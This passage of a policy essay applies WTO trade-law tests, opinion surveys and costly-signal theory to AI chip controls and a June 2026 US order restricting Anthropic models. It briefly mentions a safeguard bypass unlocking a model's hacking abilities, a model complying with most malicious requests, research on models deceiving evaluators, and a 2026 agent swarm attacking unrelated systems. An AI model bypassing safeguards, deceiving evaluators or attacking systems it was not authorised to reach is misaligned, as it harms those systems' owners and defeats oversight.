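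In December 2022, two months after the chip controls began, China filed a WTO complaint (DS615) arguing that they broke the GATT and other WTO treaties. The United States answered that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. The two sides entered consultations, the first stage of a dispute, but more than two years later China had still not asked for a panel to rule on the case. It may have feared a ruling that approved the controls, or one that weakened its own security arguments for restricting rare earths.

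Even a victory might have had no legal effect. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019. Third World Network described the Appellate Body's 2020 ruling on Australia's plain tobacco packaging as its last for the time being. A country that loses before a panel can now file an appeal that nobody can hear, which leaves the panel's ruling without legal force. The United States did this after panels rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022. The EU, China and others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

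National courts are another possible forum. Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June 2026 order, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers. A court could accept that argument without considering whether the models were dangerous.

### Who could assess the danger

The SPS Agreement relies on standards set by international bodies, such as the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food. Judges presume that a barrier is lawful if it follows these standards, so a small country doesn't need to run its own laboratories. No such body sets comparable limits for AI, for example on how often a model may fail a test of its safeguards.

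The International AI Safety Report comes closest to a shared scientific review of AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated people to its advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The report summarises research on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and makes no policy recommendations.

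Such a review has the same weakness as the cancer studies in the hormones case. A government defending a chip cap could cite it as evidence of a general danger, that capable models help hackers, but not as evidence that 50,000 more chips in Malaysia would make an attack more likely.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and report every year. Its remit excludes military uses, so it can't assess the main reason Washington gives for its chip rules. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Excluded states may trust the panel more because of that vote, but the United States, whose restrictions they most want to examine, has little reason to cooperate with it.

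National evaluators can examine a specific model. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested Chinese models, including the DeepSeek model that complied with 94% of malicious requests. DeepSeek had published the weights, so Chinese or Brazilian researchers could download the same model and repeat the test. They couldn't do that with a closed American model unless its developer gave them access.

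The centre isn't independent, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issues the export controls. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he told it to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation as well as test models. He greeted its DeepSeek results as proof that American AI was far ahead. The same evaluation measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's views, which is a political concern rather than an accident risk. The 94% figure could still be right, but a foreign government would want someone else to check it, just as the EU did not want its critics' experts to judge its beef.

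Evaluators from different countries can sometimes work on the same closed model. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards at the company's request. But the two governments are close allies, and Anthropic chose who got access.

### Secrecy, speed and dangers without precedent

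Secret evidence caused trouble even in the hormones case. The judges had almost no data on one of the six hormones, partly because the United States and Canada declined to submit any, saying that the data they knew of was confidential and belonged to companies. AI developers likewise hold most of the evidence about their models. Governments may also know from spies that a foreign army wants a certain chip, and they can't publish that without exposing the spies. Publishing a full description of how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers.

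But a government can publish its conclusion about a bypass while keeping the method secret. After the June order, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that would rate how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard the technique is to find. Officials could release these ratings. The scale would be used to assess the same companies that are drafting it, so a government or an outside scientist would need to check it for leniency.

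Speed is harder to reconcile with careful science. Fire blight has changed little in decades, while a model may be on sale for only a few months before its successor arrives. An annual international report can't help an official who learns of a bypass one day and has to act the next. Article 5.7 suits this situation because it permits action before the assessment is complete, though the official must still complete it afterwards.

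This method is hardest to apply to dangers without precedent. The apple panel could consider each step because scientists had grown the bacteria, shipped infected fruit and inspected trees. For an AI system that escapes human control, researchers can test some early steps, such as whether a model deceives its evaluators or attacks computers it isn't authorized to access, but they have no record of the later steps. Multiplying guessed probabilities would give a precise-looking answer that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

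The Appellate Body distinguished real risks from the theoretical uncertainty that always remains, because science can never prove a substance completely harmless. Loss of control over AI falls between the two. The swarm of agents that attacked unrelated systems in 2026 makes it more than a theoretical worry, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. A strict judge might demand evidence that only a catastrophe could provide, while a lenient one might let a state renew a "provisional" ban for twenty years because the danger is still poorly understood.

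Article 5.7 gives some protection against a ban being renewed endlessly, because the government has to keep looking for evidence. A state that sincerely feared losing control of AI would fund research on that risk and change its rules as results came in. If a state spent nothing on research and kept the same ban, that would be reason to doubt its sincerity, whatever the true level of danger.

### The June 2026 order under the five articles

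The order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted access to software, so the SPS Agreement does not legally apply to it. The agreement's tests still help separate the order's reasonable parts from its weak ones.

Article 2.2 would require evidence connecting the danger to the measure. The danger was credible, as Mayer Brown accepts, but accounts of the bypass differ. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic denies this and points to its tests, in which weaker models produced the same attack code.

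If Anthropic is right, the government had evidence of a general danger but little evidence about this particular route to it. The Europeans lost the hormones dispute for the same reason. If the Fox Business account is right, the evidence was specific and serious. For Mythos 5, the relevant risk was that an approved user would pass on access, and officials published nothing about how likely that was.

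Lutnick's letter doesn't mention a risk assessment, but that wouldn't settle the matter under Article 5.1, because the judges in the hormones case did not require a law to cite its studies. An assessment may exist, since Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that the government makes its own independent assessments of frontier models, according to S&P Global. But a complainant would only have to make a reasonable initial case, which Anthropic's tests would probably do. The government would then have to answer it, and would lose if it produced nothing. In June, as Just Security noted, the government had not published even the order or the reason for it. Under a rule like Article 5.8, a foreign government could have demanded an explanation on the first day.

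The result under Article 5.5 depends on what counts as comparable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seems to be the equivalent of the bait herring, because it stayed on sale even though, according to Anthropic, it could find the flaws described in Amazon's report without a bypass. Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. Officials would instead compare what the models can do without their safeguards. That distinction is defensible, but it needs evidence that someone could use the narrow bypass to reach the dangerous abilities.

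The distinction between American and foreign users is harder to defend, but a judge who followed the hormones ruling would probably still not find a disguised trade restriction. The order directly hurt Anthropic, a leading American company, whose American customers lost access along with everyone else.

The test in Article 5.6 is whether milder alternatives were available, and the answer changed during the 18 days. On 12 June Anthropic had not yet trained the classifier that now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Officials could still have restricted only Fable 5 and left Mythos 5 with its approved users, or limited the ban to countries of concern, though foreign agents could have disguised their location. By the end of June the classifier was ready and Fable 5 could pass blocked requests to a weaker model, so a continued ban would have been much harder to justify.

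Nobody can say whether these alternatives were good enough, because officials never stated what level of protection they wanted. A 99% block might satisfy a government that accepts a small risk, but not one that wants to keep out every hostile intelligence service. Mayer Brown suggests a more tailored approach for the future, in which the Commerce Department publishes technical limits for the models that concern it, so that all developers know what rules apply to them.

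The order does best under Article 5.7. Officials had learned of the bypass only a day or so earlier, and one of the powers Lutnick cited is for imposing interim controls. The government then gathered evidence, as the article would require. On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the controls in a letter saying that his department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Eighteen days is clearly a reasonable time.

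The order didn't promise a review, so the people it affected couldn't know in June that the order would be short-lived. If Lutnick reimposed the controls on the same models because of the same bypass, he could no longer call the evidence insufficient, since his own department has now tested the safeguards.

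## Surveys and experiments on how motives are judged

People abroad may doubt a government's safety claim even if it is true and backed by a careful risk assessment. This matters because a country that doubts the claim may retaliate or look for another supplier. Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries which governments they trust on AI, and psychologists have tested how much a proposal's author affects what people think of it.

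### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. According to IT-Online, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 of them between January and April 2025 and ran two separate surveys in the United States. Pew asked people whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively.

| Regulator | Trust it (median) | Don't trust it (median) | Where trust was high |
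|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 53% | 34% | Germany and the Netherlands, about 70% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, 60% or more |
| China | 27% | 60% | Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more trust than distrust |

Each median is the result for the middle country, so Greece counts as much as India. Trust also varied widely between countries. Only 7% of Japanese and 13% of Americans trusted China. The EU came first overall, but only about a third of people or fewer trusted it in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. Kenyans and Nigerians were more likely than not to trust all three, which is evidence against the idea that the Global South as a whole suspects the incumbents.

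People's trust in a country to regulate AI followed their general opinion of that country. In Turkey, 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who didn't. For China, the figures were 55% and 21%. Few respondents can have compared American and Chinese AI rules, so many were probably answering from a general impression. Americans' trust in their own government on AI similarly differed by party. A few months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted it.

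Pew asked about AI again between February and June 2026, surveying more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the West Bank and East Jerusalem among the places where people trusted China most. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, applies its headline claim to only 12 countries and regions. None of the places named by The News International was in the 2025 survey, so the result doesn't show that opinions there changed.

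Miner (2026) reports for Pew, in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, that general opinion of China has improved and general opinion of the United States has worsened. The Standard's *China overtakes the United States in global favorability* describes a survey of more than 42,000 adults in 36 countries, in which people preferred the United States in only six. If trust on AI follows general opinion, China's reputation as a regulator may have risen for reasons unrelated to AI.

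Other polls are less favorable to China. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the London consultancy Public First. In 11 countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China trailed on trust. In Australia, 28% of people trusted China to act responsibly in the world in 2026, up eight points in a year and only three points behind the United States (Lowy Institute's *Trust in China*). *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a survey in which trust in both countries' leadership fell.

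None of these polls measures why people think governments restrict AI. Pew's word "effectively" mostly concerns competence. A German who thinks the United States regulates AI badly may believe this because its president dislikes regulation, without suspecting him of a hidden motive.

### What people in China think

The Carter Center and Emory University surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026. *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports that 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's national security. Of those, 80%, or about 58% of everyone surveyed, agreed that American influence over trade and the economy was one source of the threat.

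The survey also asked how China should respond if Washington kept restricting chips:

- 40% preferred limits on exports of rare earths;
- 35% preferred more investment in Chinese chipmaking;
- 21% preferred getting round the restrictions through third countries;
- 4% preferred negotiating with the United States.

Zeller and colleagues think the preference for retaliating over building chips may express frustration. It may also reflect experience, since they note that rare earth limits had worked for China in 2025. Respondents were choosing how to respond, not explaining Washington's motives, so someone who believed that Washington sincerely feared China's army could still want to retaliate.

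The evidence closest to motive concerns Western intentions towards China in general. Many Chinese internet users think Western countries fear China's rise and intend to contain it, according to the Wilson Center's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*. Chinese officials say the same, so a poll can't easily show whether people reached this view themselves. However, in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, 71% of Chinese respondents said that trade with the United States strengthens China's national security, while 28% said that it weakens it.

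### The same proposal from a friend and from an adversary

Psychologists use the term "reactive devaluation" for the tendency to rate a proposal lower because an adversary made it. In the 1980s Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States to judge a plan for drastic cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons, varying only who had supposedly proposed it. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% of people thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

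Compared with the analysts' version, Reagan's name raised support by 10 points and Gorbachev's lowered it by 36, so the adversary's name had a much larger effect.

In the first study in *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews read a peace plan that the Israeli government had written. Those who were told it came from the Palestinians rated it less favourably than those told the truth. The second study used a Palestinian plan and included Arab citizens of Israel. Both Jews and Arabs rated the plan lower when they thought the other side had written it.

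The second study also found that when a proposal was attributed to Israel's dovish government, Arabs and Jewish "hawks" both thought it was relatively bad for their own people and good for their opponents, but Jewish "doves" did not. The hawks' distrust of their own country's government suggests that political opponents at home can provoke the same reaction as a foreign enemy.

In a third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on who they think wrote it. Many terms in AI proposals are ambiguous enough for this to happen. "Common safety standards" could mean tests that every laboratory has to pass, or tests that the leading laboratories have designed to suit themselves, and a reader may decide which is meant based on who wrote the proposal.

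How people judge a proposal can depend on the other side's reaction as well as on who made it. In a related experiment, *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read about a concession that Israel had offered and a report that the Palestinians had either accepted or rejected it. They rated the same concession differently depending on which report they read.

People may be reasoning sensibly when they do this. A pedestrian can't check the details of an arms treaty but knows that Gorbachev was unlikely to propose one that hurt the Soviet Union. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that it is reasonable to consider who supports a proposal when its value is uncertain. The mistake is to assume that whatever helps an opponent must hurt oneself. Both superpowers could have gained from fewer missiles, and the United States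 and China would both gain from fewer AI accidents.

For AI restrictions, these experiments imply that a rival's disbelief is weak evidence of bad faith. Suppose Beijing would reject a sincere American safety claim 80% of the time and an insincere one 90% of the time. An observer who starts out undecided and then hears Beijing reject a claim should raise the probability of insincerity from 50% to only about 53%. The same applies to Washington's doubts about Chinese warnings. (The percentages are invented, but any pair of similar numbers gives a similar result.)

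Disbelief from a friendly government is more informative than disbelief from a rival, because allies usually give each other the benefit of the doubt. If an ally would reject a sincere claim 20% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time, its rejection should raise the probability of insincerity from 50% to 75%. The European Commission's complaint about the Diffusion Rule therefore deserves more weight than China's, although some EU countries stood to lose chips and so weren't neutral either.

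The peace plans in these experiments offer something to both sides, so the author's name can decide whether people like them. Export controls differ because a chip ban takes something away from the buyer, who will dislike it whoever wrote it. Reactive devaluation probably affects whether the buyer believes the reason for the ban more than whether the buyer wants it lifted.

### How people respond to foreign trade barriers

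Experiments on trade show how people react to a barrier, but not what they think its purpose is. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) reports three survey experiments run in China between 2019 and 2021, each with about 3,000 people. The researchers reminded randomly chosen respondents that the United States had raised trade barriers, then asked everyone whether China should raise or lower its own, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher numbers mean more open trade.

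In April 2019, people who got no reminder averaged 6.6. The reminder lowered the average by about two thirds of a point and doubled the share who wanted more protection, from 13% to 26%. In 2021, under President Biden, it lowered the average by 0.9 points. Steinberg and Tan also reminded people about American restrictions on high-technology products, a case closer to AI chips. This made them much less willing to support technology cooperation with foreign firms.

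People who had been reminded of American barriers wanted less open trade in general, and a wish to punish the United States explained only a small part of this change. An American restriction may therefore also make Chinese people less willing to cooperate with countries that had no part in it.

State propaganda doesn't seem to be the main cause. The effect was similar in all three periods, although the Communist Party's newspaper covered trade very differently in each. In two of the surveys, among people who hadn't been reminded of American barriers, those who followed the news more closely supported trade more. Steinberg and Tan also found the effect among 1,216 people in Argentina, just after Trump announced tariffs on Argentine steel and aluminium.

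One comparison in the second experiment bears indirectly on motive. Some people read that American tariffs hit all major trading partners, while others read that the tariffs fell mainly on China. If being singled out makes people suspect containment, the second group should have reacted more strongly. It averaged 3.50, against 3.64 for the first, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Another group read that the tariffs hit everyone and that retaliation would break WTO rules. Its support for open trade was 0.4 points higher than among people who read only about the tariffs. Chinese respondents seem to have cared about the rules even when they thought the United States was behaving badly.

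The reminders gave no reason for the American barriers, so these experiments can't show whether a safety reason would have calmed anyone. Research on the EU's carbon border charge leaves a similar gap. *Distributional Consequences Shape Public Support for the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* draws on surveys of about 11,000 people in Germany, Hungary, Switzerland and Britain. Most had not formed a clear opinion of the charge, and their support depended on who would gain and lose from it. The surveys don't show what foreign exporters, such as Indian steelmakers, think Europe's motives are.

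*Perception of the Planned EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism in Asia Pacific*, a study for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, draws on 70 interviews with experts about eight countries, held between November 2020 and January 2021. The experts reported that Indians who knew about the EU's planned carbon charge on imports mostly saw it as protectionist. They expected little resistance in South Korea, and little in Singapore if the charge followed international rules.

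Indian critics objected to Europe's acting alone and to developing countries having to pay, and an earlier dispute over airline emissions had already given them a low opinion of such measures. They can't have inferred protectionism from the details of the rule, because the EU was still choosing between three designs at the time. Experts on China described the airline dispute as each side misunderstanding the other. The EU had consulted publicly for a long time, but foreign governments hadn't followed the process and saw the result as a sudden move.

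### Distrust that comes from experience

People may distrust a government because of their past dealings with it. The experts on Indonesia predicted that its long dispute with the EU over palm oil would affect how it viewed the carbon charge. The WTO's 2025 ruling showed that Indonesians who had expected unfair treatment were partly right, so it would have been a mistake to call their distrust a bias.

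Okolo and Raji note that the African Union's AI strategy counts environmental damage among the main risks of AI. They connect this to pollution from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, which they blame mostly on companies from richer countries. Yet Nigerians were among those who trusted the United States most in Pew's survey, and younger Nigerians trusted it more than older ones, by 82% to 65%. The suspicions of scholars and officials and the opinions of the public are not reliable guides to each other.

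Washington's reversal on the H20 chip in 2025 gave foreigners, including Chinese officials, good reason to doubt its next warning about a dangerous chip. But their doubt isn't additional evidence against Washington, because it rests on the same reversal. An outside observer who already knows about the H20 should judge Washington on that record and not count the doubt separately.

### An experiment on AI restrictions

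No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether people believe the reasons governments give for restricting AI. The abandoned US Diffusion Rule and China's October 2026 draft both required licences to export certain closed models, with about the same training-compute threshold. This would make an experiment fairly easy to run, because researchers could describe the shared rule accurately and attribute it to either government without deceiving participants.

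People in China, the United States, India, Brazil and Kenya would read the description in one of 18 versions, chosen at random. The versions would combine three differences:

- the author is the United States, China or an unnamed government;
- the stated reason is preventing misuse, protecting national security, or nothing at all;
- the text either does or does not mention that the country's own companies may use the same models at home.

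Each person would then divide 100 points between safety, national security and dominance, according to how much each seemed to explain the rule. With 5,400 people in each country, 1,800 would see each author, enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points in the share who put safety first.

Suppose Chinese respondents gave safety 40 points when Beijing was the author and 15 when it was Washington. Reactive devaluation or knowledge of each government's past conduct could explain that gap, but the wording couldn't. Researchers could ask half the respondents beforehand what they knew about earlier restrictions, and see whether the gap was smaller among people who knew little. They could also check whether the sentence about companies at home lowered the safety score by the same amount for both authors. If it did, people would be weighing the evidence despite starting from different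 levels of trust, whereas they would be applying a double standard if it counted only against the rival.

The experiment should include officials as well as the public, since officials choose the countermeasures. *Can Rising Powers Reassure?* (2023) offers a model. Powers and Strange asked American think tank staff and members of the public to judge the intentions of a hypothetical rising power, and varied how it gave aid and invested abroad. Chinese trade officials would be much harder to recruit, and those who agreed might give the approved answer. Retired officials and academic advisers would be easier to reach, but they might be less suspicious than the people now in office.

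## What leading AI states could do to be believed

A government could address foreigners' suspicion of its motives by doing something that a government interested only in staying ahead would consider too great a sacrifice. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal, and they have worked out when it should convince people. Describing its motives more carefully can't remove the suspicion, because a government with worse motives could use the same words.

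### When an act is convincing

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to send a costly signal. They can sink costs by taking an action that is costly at the time, whatever happens later; mobilising troops is the standard example. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that will hurt them if they break it, usually because people at home will hold it against them.

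Fearon's model concerned states that want to show they will fight, while Andrew Kydd, another American political scientist, studied states that want to show they can be trusted. In Kydd's model, they can do this if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A Soviet leader planning an invasion would have wanted to keep those troops. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, partly because there was so little empirical work on how states build trust.

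Call a state sincere if it restricts AI to prevent accidents and misuse, and strategic if it only wants to keep its lead. An act separates the two when

cost to a sincere state < gain from being believed < cost to a strategic state

Suppose a state gains 5 from being believed, whether it is sincere about safety or using it strategically to stay ahead, because other countries retaliate less and share more information about accidents. It could make its own leading developers wait six months before they release stronger models. A strategic state would lose 8 from the delay, since it gives up part of the lead it cares about most. A sincere state would lose the same business but get six months of extra testing, which it wanted anyway, so its net loss would be 3. The sincere state comes out ahead by 5 − 3 = 2, while the strategic state would end up with 5 − 8 = −3, so it doesn't order the delay.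 An observer who sees the delay can conclude that the state is sincere.

Suppose the state instead hosts a lavish summit on AI safety, which costs it 3 whether or not it is sincere. Both kinds of state come out ahead by 2, so both would host it. An observer who was 50% sure of the state's sincerity beforehand should still be 50% sure afterwards. Statements that take little money or effort fail for the same reason, since both kinds of state would make them.

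The size of the sacrifice matters too. In this example, each month of delay lowers a sincere state's payoff by 0.5 and a strategic state's by about 1.33. A strategic state would copy any delay shorter than 5 / 1.33 ≈ 3.75 months, and even a sincere state would refuse one longer than 5 / 0.5 = 10 months. Refusing an enormous sacrifice therefore doesn't show bad faith. A refusal doesn't prove a dominance motive either, because a government that mainly fears a rival's army would also lose a lot from the delay.

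### When a strategic state has more to gain

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the harder problem of how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A state that plans to exploit an overwhelming lead needs its rivals to stay calm until it has one, so it gains more from being believed than a harmless state does. If this strategic state gains 10 from being believed and loses 8 from the six-month delay, it ends up 2 better off, so it will accept the delay to fake sincerity. Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs work poorly here, because the state loses the same amount whether or not it later breaks its word.

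A change of government can also undo a signal. But Patell and Guest think the problem gets easier if adversaries doubt that AI will ever give one country so much power. They also think several modest measures together might be enough.

One of their more promising ideas is for the state to put down a deposit, which it gets back if it keeps its promise and forfeits if it breaks it. They admit that this is far from normal policy. A deposit would suit the worry about supply that Indian officials raised after the June 2026 order, because Washington answered that worry only with an assurance.

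In the earlier example, a country that rented foreign AI for its hospitals would lose $500 million if the supplier cut it off. Suppose the supplier's government deposits $500 million with a neutral bank, which pays the country if a cut-off happens. A sincere supplier, with a 5% chance of cutting the country off, expects to lose $25 million, while a strategic supplier, with a 40% chance, expects to lose $200 million. The contract is worth at most $100 million to the supplier, so only a sincere one would offer the deposit. If a strategic supplier offers it anyway, the deposit still covers the country's loss from a cut-off, so the country doesn't have to guess the supplier's motive.

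### What a leading state could offer

Limits on a country's own developers come closest to the example of the six-month delay. Such limits would hurt the leading companies, their investors and a government that values the lead. Amodei promised substantial financial backing for his June 2026 proposal to let the American government block dangerous models, and described it as a first step to "signal our seriousness". But lobbying money is a sunk cost, and a large company can afford it whatever its motives. A law would be stronger evidence, because it would also bind the company's future managers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's November speed limit among his principles for legislation.

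A strategic government could pass a sham version of such a law by setting the limit just above what its companies can already do, or by exempting models built for its military and intelligence agencies. Foreigners fear those models most, so exempting them would make the law much less convincing. A real limit might let a less careful rival catch up, which would matter a great deal if Amodei is right about Chinese laboratories.

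Inspection by outsiders exposes a company's secrets, and a state can weaken inspection by choosing friendly inspectors or hiding the important parts from them. Anthropic let METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers' work. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. This is a sensible compromise for American readers, but an official in Beijing would see an American inspector vouching for an American company on evidence nobody else can check.

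Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators the company has promised to embed will come from several organisations. Including evaluators from Brazil or India would make the plan more convincing abroad, though each additional inspector increases the risk of leaks. Inspectors could also check hardware without seeing much of what it does. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work.

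Belfield also has the most developed scheme for published entry conditions. An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify how each country regulates frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the best chips. The exporting state would lose some freedom to choose its customers, which a strategic state would resent most when a serious competitor qualified. Whether Washington would sell chips to a certified China is therefore a good test of the scheme.

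A strategic state could still write conditions that only its friends could meet. Belfield also imagines the United States and its allies training the most powerful models in a joint project, so a country could meet every condition and still have no say over those models. The risk to safety is that a country might pass inspection, buy its chips and then stop cooperating.

Sunset clauses make a restriction expire on a set date, but a government acting in bad faith could easily adopt one and keep renewing the rule. The clause would be more credible if renewal required a new published risk assessment, since a government with nothing to publish would have to let the rule lapse or admit that it had no evidence. However, a useful rule might also expire because legislators were deadlocked.

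A leading state could share compute. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute have roughly 12 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that would be about 120,000 chips, worth some $3.6 billion at $30,000 each, and more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have let most countries each import in three years. Free cloud access would be weak evidence of good intent, because a state seeking dominance might also offer it to make users dependent. Such a state would be less likely to hand over ownership of the chips. But that is also riskier, since the donor could no longer watch for misuse or switch the chips off.

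Sharing safety research is probably the weakest signal on the list. A sincere state loses little by sharing it, because it wants everyone's models to be safe, but a strategic state loses little too. Some findings would help rivals build more reliable products, and details of how people get round safeguards could help attackers. Most safety research is still worth sharing because it prevents accidents.

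Giving excluded states votes would be among the strongest signals, because it would require a state bent on dominance to give up control. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, explains that institutions can influence states both by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. A body in which excluded states could overturn a chip restriction would do both. A state seeking dominance might instead offer seats on an advisory committee, where it would give up little control. Voting could slow the response to an emergency, so the exporting state would need the power to act alone for a few weeks before the others voted.

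These measures work partly because they impose a continuing burden. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI in 2023 and classed lasting verification, such as accounting for the chips in data centres, as an "installment cost", meaning one incurred in the future. It also warned that signals can misfire. For example, a government that advertises its democratic values through AI policy may be accused of hypocrisy, and a company's conduct may contradict its government's message.

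### How the ozone treaty overcame suspicion

In the mid-1980s the United States pressed for worldwide limits on CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Many Europeans suspected a commercial motive. The American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, and European manufacturers thought that American firms had substitutes almost ready and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. They had some reason to think so, because DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986 and stood to sell costlier substitutes if governments banned the cheap CFCs.

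The United States had already borne some costs, however. It had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while European companies went on selling them. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, also bound American and foreign producers alike. Rich countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later agreed to phase them out.

Developing countries objected to the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals because they had done little of the damage. Negotiators gave those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year a ten-year grace period. China and India still stayed out, since they would still have to pay for new factories. In 1990 governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the added cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund started with $160 million for three years,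 plus $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion, and the fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million.

Developing countries also hold seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's executive committee. If the members can't reach a consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the rich ones, so neither group can outvote the other.

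The Montreal Protocol also barred members from trading CFCs with non-members, but any country could escape the ban by joining or by showing that it met the treaty's limits. States excluded by American chip controls have no similar way to gain access.

None of this proved that Washington's motives were pure. American officials expected the benefits of saving the ozone layer to far exceed the costs, and the American share of the first $160 million, about a quarter, was a small sum for the government. DuPont may have profited too. But an Indian refrigerator factory got its money whether or not DuPont profited, so India did not need to judge American motives before joining.

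An AI treaty would be harder to arrange than the ozone treaty. Countries can replace CFCs with another chemical that keeps food just as cold, but frontier AI has no harmless substitute with the same military value. AI is also more expensive. The ozone fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 would buy about 32,000 H100s, fewer than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as Poland.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

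Foreign governments may also read companies' signals as coming from the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American power.

Anthropic's refusal to serve majority Chinese-owned companies cost it revenue. An executive estimated the loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) puts it at several hundred million.

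A company that cared only about revenue would probably not have restricted sales to Chinese-owned customers, but Anthropic could still have had several other motives. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons. Chinese law can force companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, which is a national security concern. Chinese-owned customers could also distil Anthropic's models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. The restriction would therefore also help protect Anthropic from competitors, making up for part of the lost revenue.

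The ban fits a safety motive less well, because it excludes companies by ownership, however careful they are. It bars a careful Chinese-owned hospital supplier in Singapore but not a careless American-owned competitor. Anthropic also does not present the ban mainly as a safety measure. Amodei lists it among the company's actions to defend "America's lead in AI". Chhabra told senators that AI companies should put American national security first, gave the ban as an example, and recommended ways to "maintain and extend American dominance in AI". The ban is good evidence that Anthropic will give up sales to keep its models from Chinese companies, but Anthropic itself does not offer it as proof of concern for safety.

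The same statement by Amodei contains a better signal, Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons even though the Pentagon had threatened to remove the company from its systems. One of its reasons was an ordinary safety concern, that today's AI is too unreliable to control such weapons without endangering soldiers and civilians. A company that wanted only American supremacy, or only the Pentagon's money, would probably have agreed to lift them.

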